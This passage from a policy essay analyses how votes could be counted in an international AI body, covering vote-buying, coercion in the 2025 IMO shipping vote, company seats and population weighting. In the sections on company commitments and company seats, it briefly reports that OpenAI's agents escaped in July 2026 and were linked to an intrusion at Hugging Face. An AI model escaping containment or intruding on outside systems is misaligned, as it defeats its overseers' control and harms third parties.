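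Even a united EU has only 27 votes, so winning over other states can matter more than unity. Those 27 votes were probably nearly half of the opposition to the November draft, which still passed. In September 2010 the EU asked for wider rights to speak and make proposals in the Assembly, and the other members voted by 76 to 71 to postpone the question. The EU won most of what it wanted the following May, by 180 votes to none, after agreeing to a text that let other regional organisations seek the same rights.

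Voting records probably overstate what blocs achieve, because governments that already agree would vote the same way without a bloc. A better test is whether members stay together when their interests differ. Kovács and colleagues note that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia acted jointly on migration, where they agreed, but that Russia's invasion of Ukraine strained their alliance.

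The Group of 77 faced such a test at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. Tuvalu, which is threatened by rising seas, called for a new binding treaty that would also have put obligations on large developing countries. China and India opposed it. The United States then settled the main terms of the final accord with China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Most of the group was not in that meeting, and several members objected so strongly that the conference could only "take note" of the accord.

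An AI agreement could divide the group along the same line. China hosts far more compute than any other member and already has a separate channel to Washington. If China and the United States agreed between themselves to limit training runs, the rest of the group would still have a majority in the Assembly but would have lost its most powerful member on the most important question.

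## Can votes be bought or forced?

A government can also pay or threaten other delegations to win a vote it would otherwise lose. These *side payments* may be aid, market access, visa bans or tariffs, and governments usually arrange them in private. How an AI body counted votes would determine which delegations were worth approaching, and therefore roughly how much a government would have to offer or threaten to win a majority.

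### The price of a majority

The table gives the smallest number of UN members that could pass a proposal if all members voted. It uses UN population estimates for 2026, the current scale of budget contributions and the early 2025 estimates of compute.

| Basis for votes | Fewest states for a majority | Fewest states for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 97 | 129 |
| Square root of population | about 36 | about 61 |
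| Population | 7 | about 17 |
| Money owed to the UN budget | 4 | 8 |
| Compute on the state's territory | 1 | 1 |

If votes were weighted by population, India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would together have a majority, since about 51 per cent of the world's people live there. If every member had an equal vote, the 97 smallest members would have a majority with about 285 million people between them, which is 3.4 per cent of the total population and roughly the population of Indonesia.

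Suppose a proposed rule would cost every person in the world $1 a year, and each government wants full compensation before it votes yes. A buyer seeking a majority would start with the cheapest votes. If each state had one vote, the buyer could pay the 97 smallest states a total of $285 million. If votes were proportional to the square root of population, it would need about 157 states and $1.6 billion. If votes were proportional to population, any majority would contain at least half of the world's people, so the buyer would have to pay at least $4.1 billion.

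Population weighting would leave small states with little voting power to sell. In this example, Tuvalu would ask for $10,000 and India for almost $1.5 billion, but under equal voting the buyer would get one vote from either.

But seven governments can keep a private deal quiet more easily than 97 can. An opponent of Russia's AI draft in November would have had to turn 11 of its 79 supporters to produce a tie, which counts as a rejection. Under population weighting, turning India or China alone might have been enough. Governments of that size would be unlikely to sell a vote for ordinary aid. They would want lower tariffs or access to chips, which are harder to trace to a vote. Population weighting would therefore stop a rich state from winning cheaply by buying small delegations' votes, but it would let a handful of large states settle the result among themselves.

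A buyer may pay far less for votes than the result costs the voters. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in 2007 that this can happen when each offer depends on how everyone else votes. Suppose three states have one vote each, and a proposal would cost each of them 10 if it passed by majority. The buyer promises every state that votes yes a payment of 11 if its vote turns out to be decisive, and 1 if it doesn't. Each state is then better off by 1 if it votes yes, because a decisive vote brings 11 against a loss of 10, and any other vote brings 1 without changing the result. All three therefore vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the buyer pays 3 for a result that costs the states 30.

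Under unanimity, every yes vote would be decisive, and the buyer would owe 33. The trick works best against many small votes, so equal voting is especially vulnerable.

Threats can be even cheaper than bribes, because a government has to pay when a bribe works but has an expense from a threat only when the threat fails and it has to carry it out. One public announcement can also threaten a hundred small states at once. Threats therefore suit a body with equal votes, provided the state making them controls something that most of the others need.

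### What studies of aid have found

Donors give more to their friends, and friends tend to vote alike, so a simple correlation between aid and votes doesn't show that aid buys votes. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, separated payment from friendship by using the fact that ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate. They compared the US aid each developing country received on and off the Council from 1946 to 2001. Aid was 59 per cent higher during a term. For a country with the average amount of aid in the sample, that would be an extra $16 million or so a year in 1996 prices.

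A country growing closer to Washington might have won both a seat on the UN Security Council and more US aid, so two further checks tested whether the seat itself brought the aid. The first ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the quietest third of years, members got essentially no extra aid, but in the busiest third their US aid rose by almost 170 per cent. Countries begin campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they cannot arrange to serve during a crisis. The second check was the timing of the aid, which also fits payment for votes better than closer ties. Aid was no higher in the year before a country's election to the Council, rose in the election year, stayed up through the term and then fell back towards its old level.

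The estimates are imprecise. The statistical uncertainty range for the 170 per cent figure is about 14 to 540 per cent. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but by 53 per cent in the busiest years. Most of the UN effect seems to have come from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

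Kuziemko and Werker measured the value of a seat but not how members voted. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* adds voting records from 1960 to 2015. It finds that the United States gave more direct aid to its allies and rewarded less friendly states through IMF loans. The reason, according to *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies*, is that voters at home may punish a government they catch sending their taxes to a hostile state.

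These results are hard to reconcile with the voting-power indices. On the Shapley–Shubik index, according to a calculation that Kuziemko and Werker cite, each permanent member has 19.6 per cent of the power in the Council and each elected member has less than 0.2 per cent. Votes with so little power should hardly be worth buying. The most likely explanation is that the United States wanted broad support as well as a legal majority, because a resolution that passes with 14 votes carries more authority than one that passes with nine. A decision to restrict frontier AI would probably also carry more authority with broad support.

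The General Assembly is harder to study because its members never rotate off. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, analysed 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and separated aid by type and donor. They found strong evidence that American aid bought votes, mainly through grants and general budget support, which governments can spend largely as they like. Aid from the other G7 countries showed no comparable pattern, though it should have if poor countries simply voted with friendly donors. This evidence is still weaker than the evidence from the Security Council, because a new pro-American government might vote with the United States and receive more aid without any bargain.

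Whaling offers a cleaner test of whether aid buys votes, at least in design. Dippel (2015) points out in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* that the same two groups of donors opposed each other over the same question at the International Whaling Commission for three decades, while poorer members changed sides. A researcher can therefore check whether a donor's aid to a country changes after that country switches. This is harder in most organisations, where the subjects change and donors take different sides from one to the next. Japan, the main whaling donor, largely followed conventional criteria in its aid between 1973 and 2005, but it did not apply some of them to Commission members, possibly to influence votes. Miller and Dolsak (2007) note in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* that whaling matters very little to Japan's economy but a good deal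 to its culture. The size of an industry therefore doesn't show how willing a government is to pay for votes.

### The shipping vote

The clearest recent case of alleged coercion comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. In April 2025 its members voted 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, to approve a plan to charge ships $100 or $380 a tonne for excess greenhouse gas emissions, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. They were due to adopt it formally in October.

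The United States used the six months in between to campaign against the plan. Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025) announced this aim in August, in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. In October, US officials publicly threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, cites nine diplomats who described private threats. An Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors would not be able to go ashore in American ports, and Caribbean diplomats were told that they might never enter the United States again. In *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, E&E News cites eight European sources who said delegates had reported similar personal threats, and one official mentioned relatives'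 visas. The US government denied intimidating anyone but readily admitted derailing the plan. Its energy secretary said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

On 17 October, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year, and the IMO's lawyers ruled that this procedural motion came first, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. It needed only a simple majority, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*, so it would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it.

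It is hard to tell how many votes the threats changed. China, India and Kenya had supported the plan in April and voted for delay in October, but China seems unlikely to have changed its vote over shore leave for its sailors. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea worried that shipping charges would raise the price of imports, and wanted to know how the IMO would share out the money. Seas At Risk says some governments voted for delay without opposing the plan itself. In India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, researchers at University College London considered American and Saudi pressure central but the full explanation "difficult to decompose". Unlike the Security Council studies, this case has no comparison group of states that escaped the pressure.

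Population weighting would almost certainly not have saved the plan. India, China, the United States and Saudi Arabia have about 40 per cent of the world's people, and many other governments abstained or stayed away. If India and China had kept to their April position, the delay would probably have failed under population weighting, whatever US officials said to Caribbean diplomats. The result would have depended on India and China, which are hard to threaten but able to make a deal.

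The IMO also counts objections after it adopts an amendment of this kind. The amendment takes effect unless a third of the parties object, or parties that together have at least half of the world's shipping tonnage do. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of that tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. One of Finland's delegates told Dialogue Earth that American lobbying had concentrated on small islands and on states with large shipping registers. An AI body that counted compute as belonging to the state where it is located could create similar targets for lobbying, if foreign companies built enough data centres in a small country.

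The plan did not recover in 2026. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the plan came through talks in early September largely intact. In late November, most states that spoke in a working group still backed its main features, but the group did not agree on a text, according to *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (Ship & Bunker, 2026). The organisers then gave the day reserved for the adoption vote to the IMO's regular environment committee, which finished on 4 December without adopting anything.

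Members instead accepted an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces two sets of emission targets with one, at least at first. It would also let shipowners invest in green projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into a common fund. That idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest.

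The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He argued that forcing a vote at the expense of unity would have made the later work on guidelines and verification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He may be right, since governments would have to enforce the plan in their ports. But the opponents, who had lost a vote by almost four to one in April 2025, obtained a weaker text without having to win a vote on the substance.

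### Secret ballots and other remedies

A secret ballot stops a buyer from checking whether a delegation voted as promised, which is already the main difficulty in buying votes. It would defeat Dal Bó's scheme, because the buyer could not tell whom to pay. Japan repeatedly asked the Whaling Commission for secret ballots, arguing that they would protect small states from campaigners' boycotts, but Japan's opponents refused. Secrecy appeals to governments under pressure from either side, including those that may already have taken money.

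Even with a secret ballot, a state can pay a delegation to stay away, since everyone can see who is absent, or threaten to punish a whole region if the result goes against it. The General Assembly elects members of the Security Council by secret ballot, yet *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win. This might reflect gratitude more than vote-buying, but money clearly still matters when the ballot is secret. Secrecy also doesn't protect candidates from threats. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in May 2026 the United States threatened to revoke the Palestinian delegation's visas unless its ambassador stopped running for vice-president of the Assembly.

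Secret voting makes governments less accountable. A parliament could not find out whether its own government had voted for a cap on training runs, and a minister could promise at home to vote one way and then vote the other. Secrecy seems acceptable for electing officials but hard to defend when the vote is on binding rules.

Higher thresholds make it more expensive to buy a decision and cheaper to buy its defeat. If the shipping vote of April 2025 had needed only a simple majority, opponents would have had to persuade 24 of the 63 supporters to vote against the measure to defeat it. Adoption was expected to require two thirds, according to Herbert's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*, and with the same vote count, switching 11 supporters would have been enough. If opponents had only persuaded supporters to abstain, they would have needed 32, because abstentions do not count towards the total.

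A high voting threshold protects whatever rules already exist. In 2006, whaling states in the Whaling Commission won a declaration against the ban on commercial whaling by 33 votes to 32. Lifting the ban required three quarters of the votes, so it stayed in place, and any money spent on securing that majority achieved very little. There is no global limit on frontier AI today, so for now a high threshold would make it harder to adopt one. It might be more useful later, if members wanted to stop a rich state from buying enough votes to lift a limit they had already agreed.

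Double majorities have a similar bias. To pass a proposal that needed a majority of both states and population, a buyer would have to win over 97 governments representing half of the world's people, so it would face both the larger number of deals and the higher price. To block one, it could choose whichever count was easier. In the $1-a-head example, $285 million would still buy 97 small states and deny the proposal a majority of members. Seven large governments could deny it a majority of the population by agreeing in private, without paying anyone. The rule also slows decisions, because negotiators have to assemble two majorities for every proposal.

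Drafters could also make it harder to postpone a vote. If the IMO had required a two-thirds majority to adjourn for a year, the motion would have failed. Governments would then have had to vote openly on the plan, although this alone would not have saved it, because the 49 votes against delay were far short of the two thirds needed for adoption. A shorter gap between approval and adoption would leave less time to pressure governments, but also less time for parliaments to study what their governments were about to accept.

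An AI organisation could keep votes public and require governments to publish their side agreements, which would expose payments for votes. The UN Charter already requires members to register their treaties, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. The AI organisation could extend this rule to any aid, loan or chip licence that a government had promised in connection with a vote. Enforcement would be weak, because governments would not register threats and an IMF loan agreement need not mention a vote. Researchers can detect patterns of payments in public records, as they did with Security Council members, but usually years after the decision.

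Disclosure rules, unlike an outright ban, would still allow useful side payments. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries, for example, worked on published terms and covered costs that the treaty imposed. An AI agreement may need a similar fund for countries that give up building large data centres. However, negotiators would lose some speed and discretion if they had to publish every offer, because the next government would treat each one as a starting price.

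## How are firms represented?

Companies also try to sway delegations, and on frontier AI they have more to bargain with than most governments. A few of them own the leading models, and companies own most of the chips. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset of large AI computing systems, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in early 2025. Governments that signed a treaty to limit training runs would therefore be making commitments about machines they mostly don't own.

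National laws can close this gap, but officials need companies' help to work out what a limit would cost and how inspectors could check it. Companies therefore get to give their views in most negotiations, but they usually have no vote.

### Speaking without a vote

Firms are least visible when their staff join a national delegation. American delegations to telecommunications conferences routinely include company staff as advisers, who are supposed to follow the government's instructions. In shipping, the separation between company and government is less clear. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, reported in 2017 that business representatives sat on almost a third of the national delegations at a meeting of the International Maritime Organization's environment committee. The Marshall Islands has left much of its representation there to the American company that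 runs its shipping register. A company that represents a state can use all of that state's rights, including its vote.

Companies can rarely become UN observers in their own name because the usual accreditation is for non-profit organisations, so business associations represent them instead. The General Assembly made the International Chamber of Commerce an observer in December 2016, so it can attend and speak but not vote.

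A forum can also invite a company to speak. According to the UN's record of Security Council practice, rule 39 lets the Council invite outsiders to supply information. These invitations are procedural decisions, so no permanent member can veto them. An invited speaker can't propose a text and takes on no obligations by speaking.

Companies can also influence technical details through standards bodies. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, each with one vote. A draft standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. But experts write the drafts, and many of them work for companies, which can afford to send staff to meetings for years. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international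 standards where suitable ones exist. An agreed method for measuring training compute could therefore determine which models a cap applied to, long before any delegation voted on the cap.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies can also make promises directly to governments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

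By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, counting a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2025 California made part of their promise law, passing an act that requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains similar commitments, but signing it was voluntary and Meta refused.

The promise to stop is much harder to enforce, because each company judges whether its own model has become too dangerous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several outside experts thought OpenAI might have passed its own "critical" threshold when its agents escaped in July 2026. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. By the end of the month it had shut down the research model involved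 but had not confirmed whether the threshold had been met. Voluntary commitments don't provide for an inspector to make that judgement, but a treaty could.

### Where companies have had a formal role

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which has set standards for working conditions since 1919, lets business representatives vote. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, each member state sends four delegates to the yearly conference, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. Each delegate votes individually, so India's employer delegate can vote against the Indian government.

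Governments nominate all four delegates, but they must choose the employer and the worker in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, where these exist. If a government names only one of the two, that person may speak but not vote, which removes the advantage of sending an employer without a worker.

The ILO has 187 members, so full delegations would cast 748 votes, half of them from governments. A new labour treaty needs two thirds of the votes cast, so even with every government's support it would need another 125 votes from employers or workers. The constitution requires a committee of government representatives to approve the budget and each state's share of it.

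Employers have sometimes blocked a text by abstaining. A vote is void unless at least half of the delegates attending vote yes or no. In June 2005 a treaty on work in fishing received 288 votes to 8 but fell one vote short of the quorum because 139 delegates, most of them employers, abstained. The conference adopted a revised treaty two years later.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, gives companies much less power. A company can join as a *sector member* if it pays a fee and the state concerned approves. Sector members can submit proposals, provide chairs for technical groups, and help adopt technical recommendations and decide how their sector works. They can't vote at treaty conferences or in the ITU's governing council.

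States also have the final say on recommendations. Under the ITU's faster approval procedure, which covers standards without policy consequences, companies can comment on a draft and help revise it. If disagreement remains, two states can block the draft by objecting at the deciding meeting, but companies can't block it on their own. The recommendations are voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

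Intelsat, the satellite organisation, went further by letting a private company occupy a state's seat. According to Forethought, the US State Department wanted the American part of the project to be publicly owned, and didn't want companies negotiating directly on such a sensitive matter. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it expected legislation to take longer. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with some state influence. Telecommunications companies and the general public each got half of the shares and six of the 15 directors, and the president appointed the other three.

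COMSAT represented the United States on Intelsat's governing committee, where it cast the country's votes, which were a majority, under government guidance on foreign policy. It also managed the satellite system for Intelsat, so the largest voter was supervising its own work. Some of COMSAT's owners also had a conflict of interest. AT&T, for example, bought more than a quarter of the shares and ran undersea cables that competed with satellites. The permanent agreement transferred management to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979.

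No American AI company could easily represent the country as COMSAT did, because several rivals lead the field and none would want another to hold the national seat. A jointly owned company could represent them all, but its directors would first have to agree how to vote. Forethought's plan for an AI project would avoid this problem because companies would buy non-voting shares.

### Company chiefs at the UN

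Companies had spoken to the Security Council about AI before 2026. The Council held its first two formal meetings on the subject in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the first, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke at the second. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the Secretary-General and two academics as the expected speakers for the September 2025 debate.

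Three of the four speakers invited for 23 September 2026 ran companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate reports of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them. He told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and called for accountable governments to shape them. Amodei agreed that the risks were too large for any one company to manage. In the reported remarks, neither asked for a vote in an international body.

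*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bengio as saying that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". He also rejected the argument that competition prevents the companies from slowing down, saying that the race results from their own choices.

The choice of speakers was also lopsided by nationality. On the day of the meeting, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were expected to brief the Council. Neither was among the four speakers Xinhua named afterwards, and Xinhua described all three companies that spoke as American. Russia's representative told the meeting that dialogue on AI should rest on consensus and remain between governments.

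Attendance was much broader at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, including technology companies. Broad attendance is easier to arrange when a meeting makes no binding rules, because the organisers don't have to decide whose vote counts. *Dialogue as Governance* describes universal access to AI technology as the theme most likely to produce real commitments. To provide that access, governments would need the cooperation of the companies that own the technology, unless they built their own or forced the companies to share.

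### Staff and their employers

People who build frontier models don't always agree with their employers. On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

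Senior leaders signed the letter alongside staff, so it was not a staff revolt. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also backed the employees' aims in a company statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

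The signatories had different reasons to want governments involved. A researcher may fear losing control of a system, while an executive may also fear losing customers to a rival that doesn't slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want government-backed checks that apply equally to every company. The letter is therefore better evidence of support across several companies for common rules than of what staff would say if their employers disagreed.

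Another letter shows more clearly how the positions of a company and its employees can differ. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. A company delegate in an AI body would presumably have defended whatever deal the company reached, leaving the employees who signed unrepresented.

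A workers' delegate like the ILO's wouldn't necessarily bring what AI firms' staff know into the negotiations. Frontier AI researchers are few and mostly not in unions, so a delegate chosen by a country's largest unions would speak mainly for people whose jobs AI might change. Those people have a good claim to be heard, but they are unlikely to know what happened inside a test environment. Protecting employees who report dangers to an international inspector would probably reveal more of that knowledge than giving staff a seat.

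### Should companies have seats?

A legal duty to answer questions seems more useful than a formal seat for getting information from companies. Supporters of seats can argue that companies know things governments need to know. OpenAI could see from its own records what its agents had done in July, and Hugging Face knew about the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. Delegations writing rules on incidents would want to hear from both, but companies can testify without a vote, and a company with a vote could still withhold embarrassing facts.

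A stronger argument for representing companies is that they would have to carry out any limit on training and can move some of their work between countries. If they had helped to write the limit, they might design their systems to make inspection easier and have less reason to look for loopholes. The ozone talks suggest that this kind of cooperation doesn't require a vote. DuPont, the largest producer of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, endorsed international limits in 1986, a year before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It had invested in substitutes and stood to sell them.

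DuPont's position also illustrates the danger of *capture*, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A company can sincerely support a rule and still want the version that hurts its competitors most. Leading AI developers might favour costly safety tests that they could afford and newcomers couldn't, which would revive Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping. Bengio's criticism points to a more basic conflict of interest, since companies with votes would be deciding whether their own choices needed limits.

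Companies' statements to diplomats also commit them to very little, so they are a poor substitute for obligations. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week after their leaders called for pacing frontier AI development. The releases don't prove bad faith, because the companies could believe the new models were safe and still want common rules for later ones.

Defenders of company seats can reply that lobbying happens anyway and that a formal seat would bring it into the open. A recorded vote would at least show where a company stood. But the company could keep lobbying its government in private, so its interests could count twice. Suppose a body has 187 member states, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, everyone votes, and every company delegate opposes the proposal. The table shows how many governments the companies would also need to win over to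 block it.

| Votes for each state | Total votes | Votes needed to block | Governments that companies must win over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | 187 | 63 | 63 |
| Two government, one employer, one worker (the ILO's rule) | 748 | 250 | 32 |
| Two government, one company | 561 | 188 | 1 |
| One government, one company | 374 | 125 | 0 |

Employers have only a quarter of the votes in the ILO, but its rule halves the number of governments needed to block a decision. If an AI body copied the ILO's model but left out the workers' delegates, a united industry would need the support of just one government, which would give it something close to a veto.

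AI companies often disagree with each other. In July 2026, nearly every major technology company signed an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign it (Willison 2026) and published its own position three days later. Companies also disagree with their own governments. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei asked for global cooperation on standards at the same meeting where the White House science adviser warned against global governance. Double counting is therefore not automatic. It would be most likely when a company and its government already agreed, which is also when outsiders would find them hardest to resist.

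Deciding which companies should fill the seats would be difficult. Most states have no frontier developer, so their company delegates would come from businesses that use AI or from local subsidiaries of foreign developers. If Google's subsidiaries supplied the delegates for 20 countries, one American company could have 20 votes. Drafters could count each corporate group once, or reserve a few seats for the largest developers worldwide. Reserved seats would go mostly to American and Chinese companies, and the list would need frequent changes as new developers caught up.

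The ITU's approach avoids most of these difficulties. Under it, companies could see drafts, propose changes and speak, but only governments could vote. An AI body could also require companies to answer inspectors' questions and publish their written submissions, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous technical details. Companies could still lobby at home, where governments decide their positions before sending delegations.

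## Who speaks for populations?

A company that fails to persuade its own government can lobby other delegations or ask to speak at the UN. Most citizens have no such alternative. Weighting votes by population wouldn't give them one, because a single delegation would still cast all of a country's votes.

### How a minority can win

Suppose three countries with 100 people each vote on a cap on training runs. Each delegation has one vote per person and follows the majority at home.

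| Country | People in favour | People against | Delegation's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 49 | 100 for |
| B | 51 | 49 | 100 for |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 against |
| Total | 102 | 198 | 200 for, 100 against |

The cap passes by two to one, although 66 per cent of the people oppose it. A and B have 98 opponents of the cap between them, and their delegations cast those people's votes in favour.

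Even when delegations' votes are weighted by population, a proposal can pass without the support of most people. Under simple majority, delegations with just over half of the votes can win, and each may have just over half of its people behind it, so the support of just over a quarter of all people can be enough. In a global vote, for example, the seven largest countries could win together with only about 26 per cent of humanity behind them. A two-thirds threshold raises the minimum to about a third, and only unanimity guarantees that most people agree.

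All this assumes that governments follow opinion at home, and many don't have to. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, classed 91 of 179 countries as autocracies in 2024 and estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in them. On that count, moving from equal votes to population weighting would raise the autocracies' share of the votes from about half to almost three quarters. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy over the Indian government's objections. If India were counted as a democracy, the autocracies' share under population weighting would be about 54 per cent.

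### Letting a delegation split its votes

If A and B each cast 51 votes for the cap and 49 against, it would fail by 198 to 102, as it would in a vote of all the people. A few organisations already let countries or directors split their votes.

| Body | Rule |
|---|---|
| IMF Executive Board | A director who represents several countries must cast all their votes the same way |
| Asian Development Bank board | A director who represents several countries may divide their votes |
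| International Labour Organization conference | A country's government, employer and worker delegates vote separately |
| Inter-Parliamentary Union | A national parliament's delegation may divide its votes |

The Asian Development Bank divides votes by government, and the labour conference divides them by economic interest. Only the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, comes close to dividing votes by political opinion. It also gives larger countries more votes, though not nearly in proportion to their populations. A parliament from a country with under a million people normally has 10 votes, while China's and India's have 23 each. The Union's resolutions, including one on AI in October 2024, are not binding.

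A government that splits its votes gives up most of its influence. If Country A has 100 votes and splits them 51 to 49, it moves the result by only two votes, whereas casting them all the same way would move it by 100. If A and B split their votes but C's unelected government casts all of its votes together, C will decide almost every question on which A and B are each closely divided. The economists Kazuya Kikuchi and Yukio Koriyama showed in 2023 that each group does better by casting its votes as a unit whatever the others do, though all of them may be worse off when every group does this. Splitting would therefore have to be compulsory, and inspectors could hardly establish what people think in a country without free elections or polls.

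Drafters could instead adjust the weights in advance. In *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025) adapt a model of magnets to voting, using a number for each country to represent how strongly its citizens influence one another. They propose estimating this number from past votes, then choosing weights that make the council's decisions reflect the popular will. When the influence is weak, the typical gap between yes and no votes grows with the square root of the population, as in Penrose's rule, but above a critical level the gap grows in proportion to the population.

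This would correct the average error, but A and B could still outvote the popular majority on a particular question. The correction also requires a record of honest votes. A government that announced 99 per cent support in a rigged referendum would appear to have a very united population and would probably gain extra weight.

### The 118 missing states

No voting rule helps people whose governments aren't in the forum. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that advised the UN Secretary-General, compared participation in seven international AI initiatives. Of the 193 UN members, 118 took part in none of them, and seven took part in all: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

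The sample consisted of seven initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G20's AI principles, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The expert group left out regional initiatives and the UN's own, which include all UN member states.

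That choice explains the figure of seven, because no country outside the G7 could have joined the G7 statement in the sample. The figure of 118 is more informative, because most of the other initiatives could have included more countries. The 118 absent countries included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group.

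The 118 states that took part in none of the initiatives make up 61 per cent of the UN's members but have only about 30 per cent of the world's population, because India, China, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria each took part in at least one. But taking part could mean only endorsing a finished declaration. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits India and the African Union with an active role at the Paris summit, yet concludes that a few countries still set the agenda and more than 100 have no meaningful voice.

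A region's absence may also affect which subjects come up. *Governing AI for Humanity* points out that the major initiatives paid relatively little attention to some regions' priorities, such as access to computing power and the governance of training data. It plausibly attributes this to underrepresentation, but the rich countries that were present might have resisted those subjects even if those regions had been better represented.

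Morocco's ambassador to the UN was still citing 118 as the current number in June 2026, iAfrica reported. The figure dates from 2024, and far fewer governments are now missing from every forum. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, and Iran, Pakistan, Tanzania and Vietnam, all among the 118, have helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization. But neither forum has any authority over American developers, and the United States and China still hold talks without anyone else.

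### One diplomat, several meetings

A government with a seat also needs negotiators. A large foreign ministry can send separate specialists on chips, trade law and model testing, while a small one may send a single diplomat who also covers health and fisheries. If three working groups meet at once, that diplomat misses at least two and may first see a text when it is nearly final. The political scientist Diana Panke found in a 2013 book on the General Assembly that states with fewer staff and less expertise negotiate less actively, although their votes count the same.

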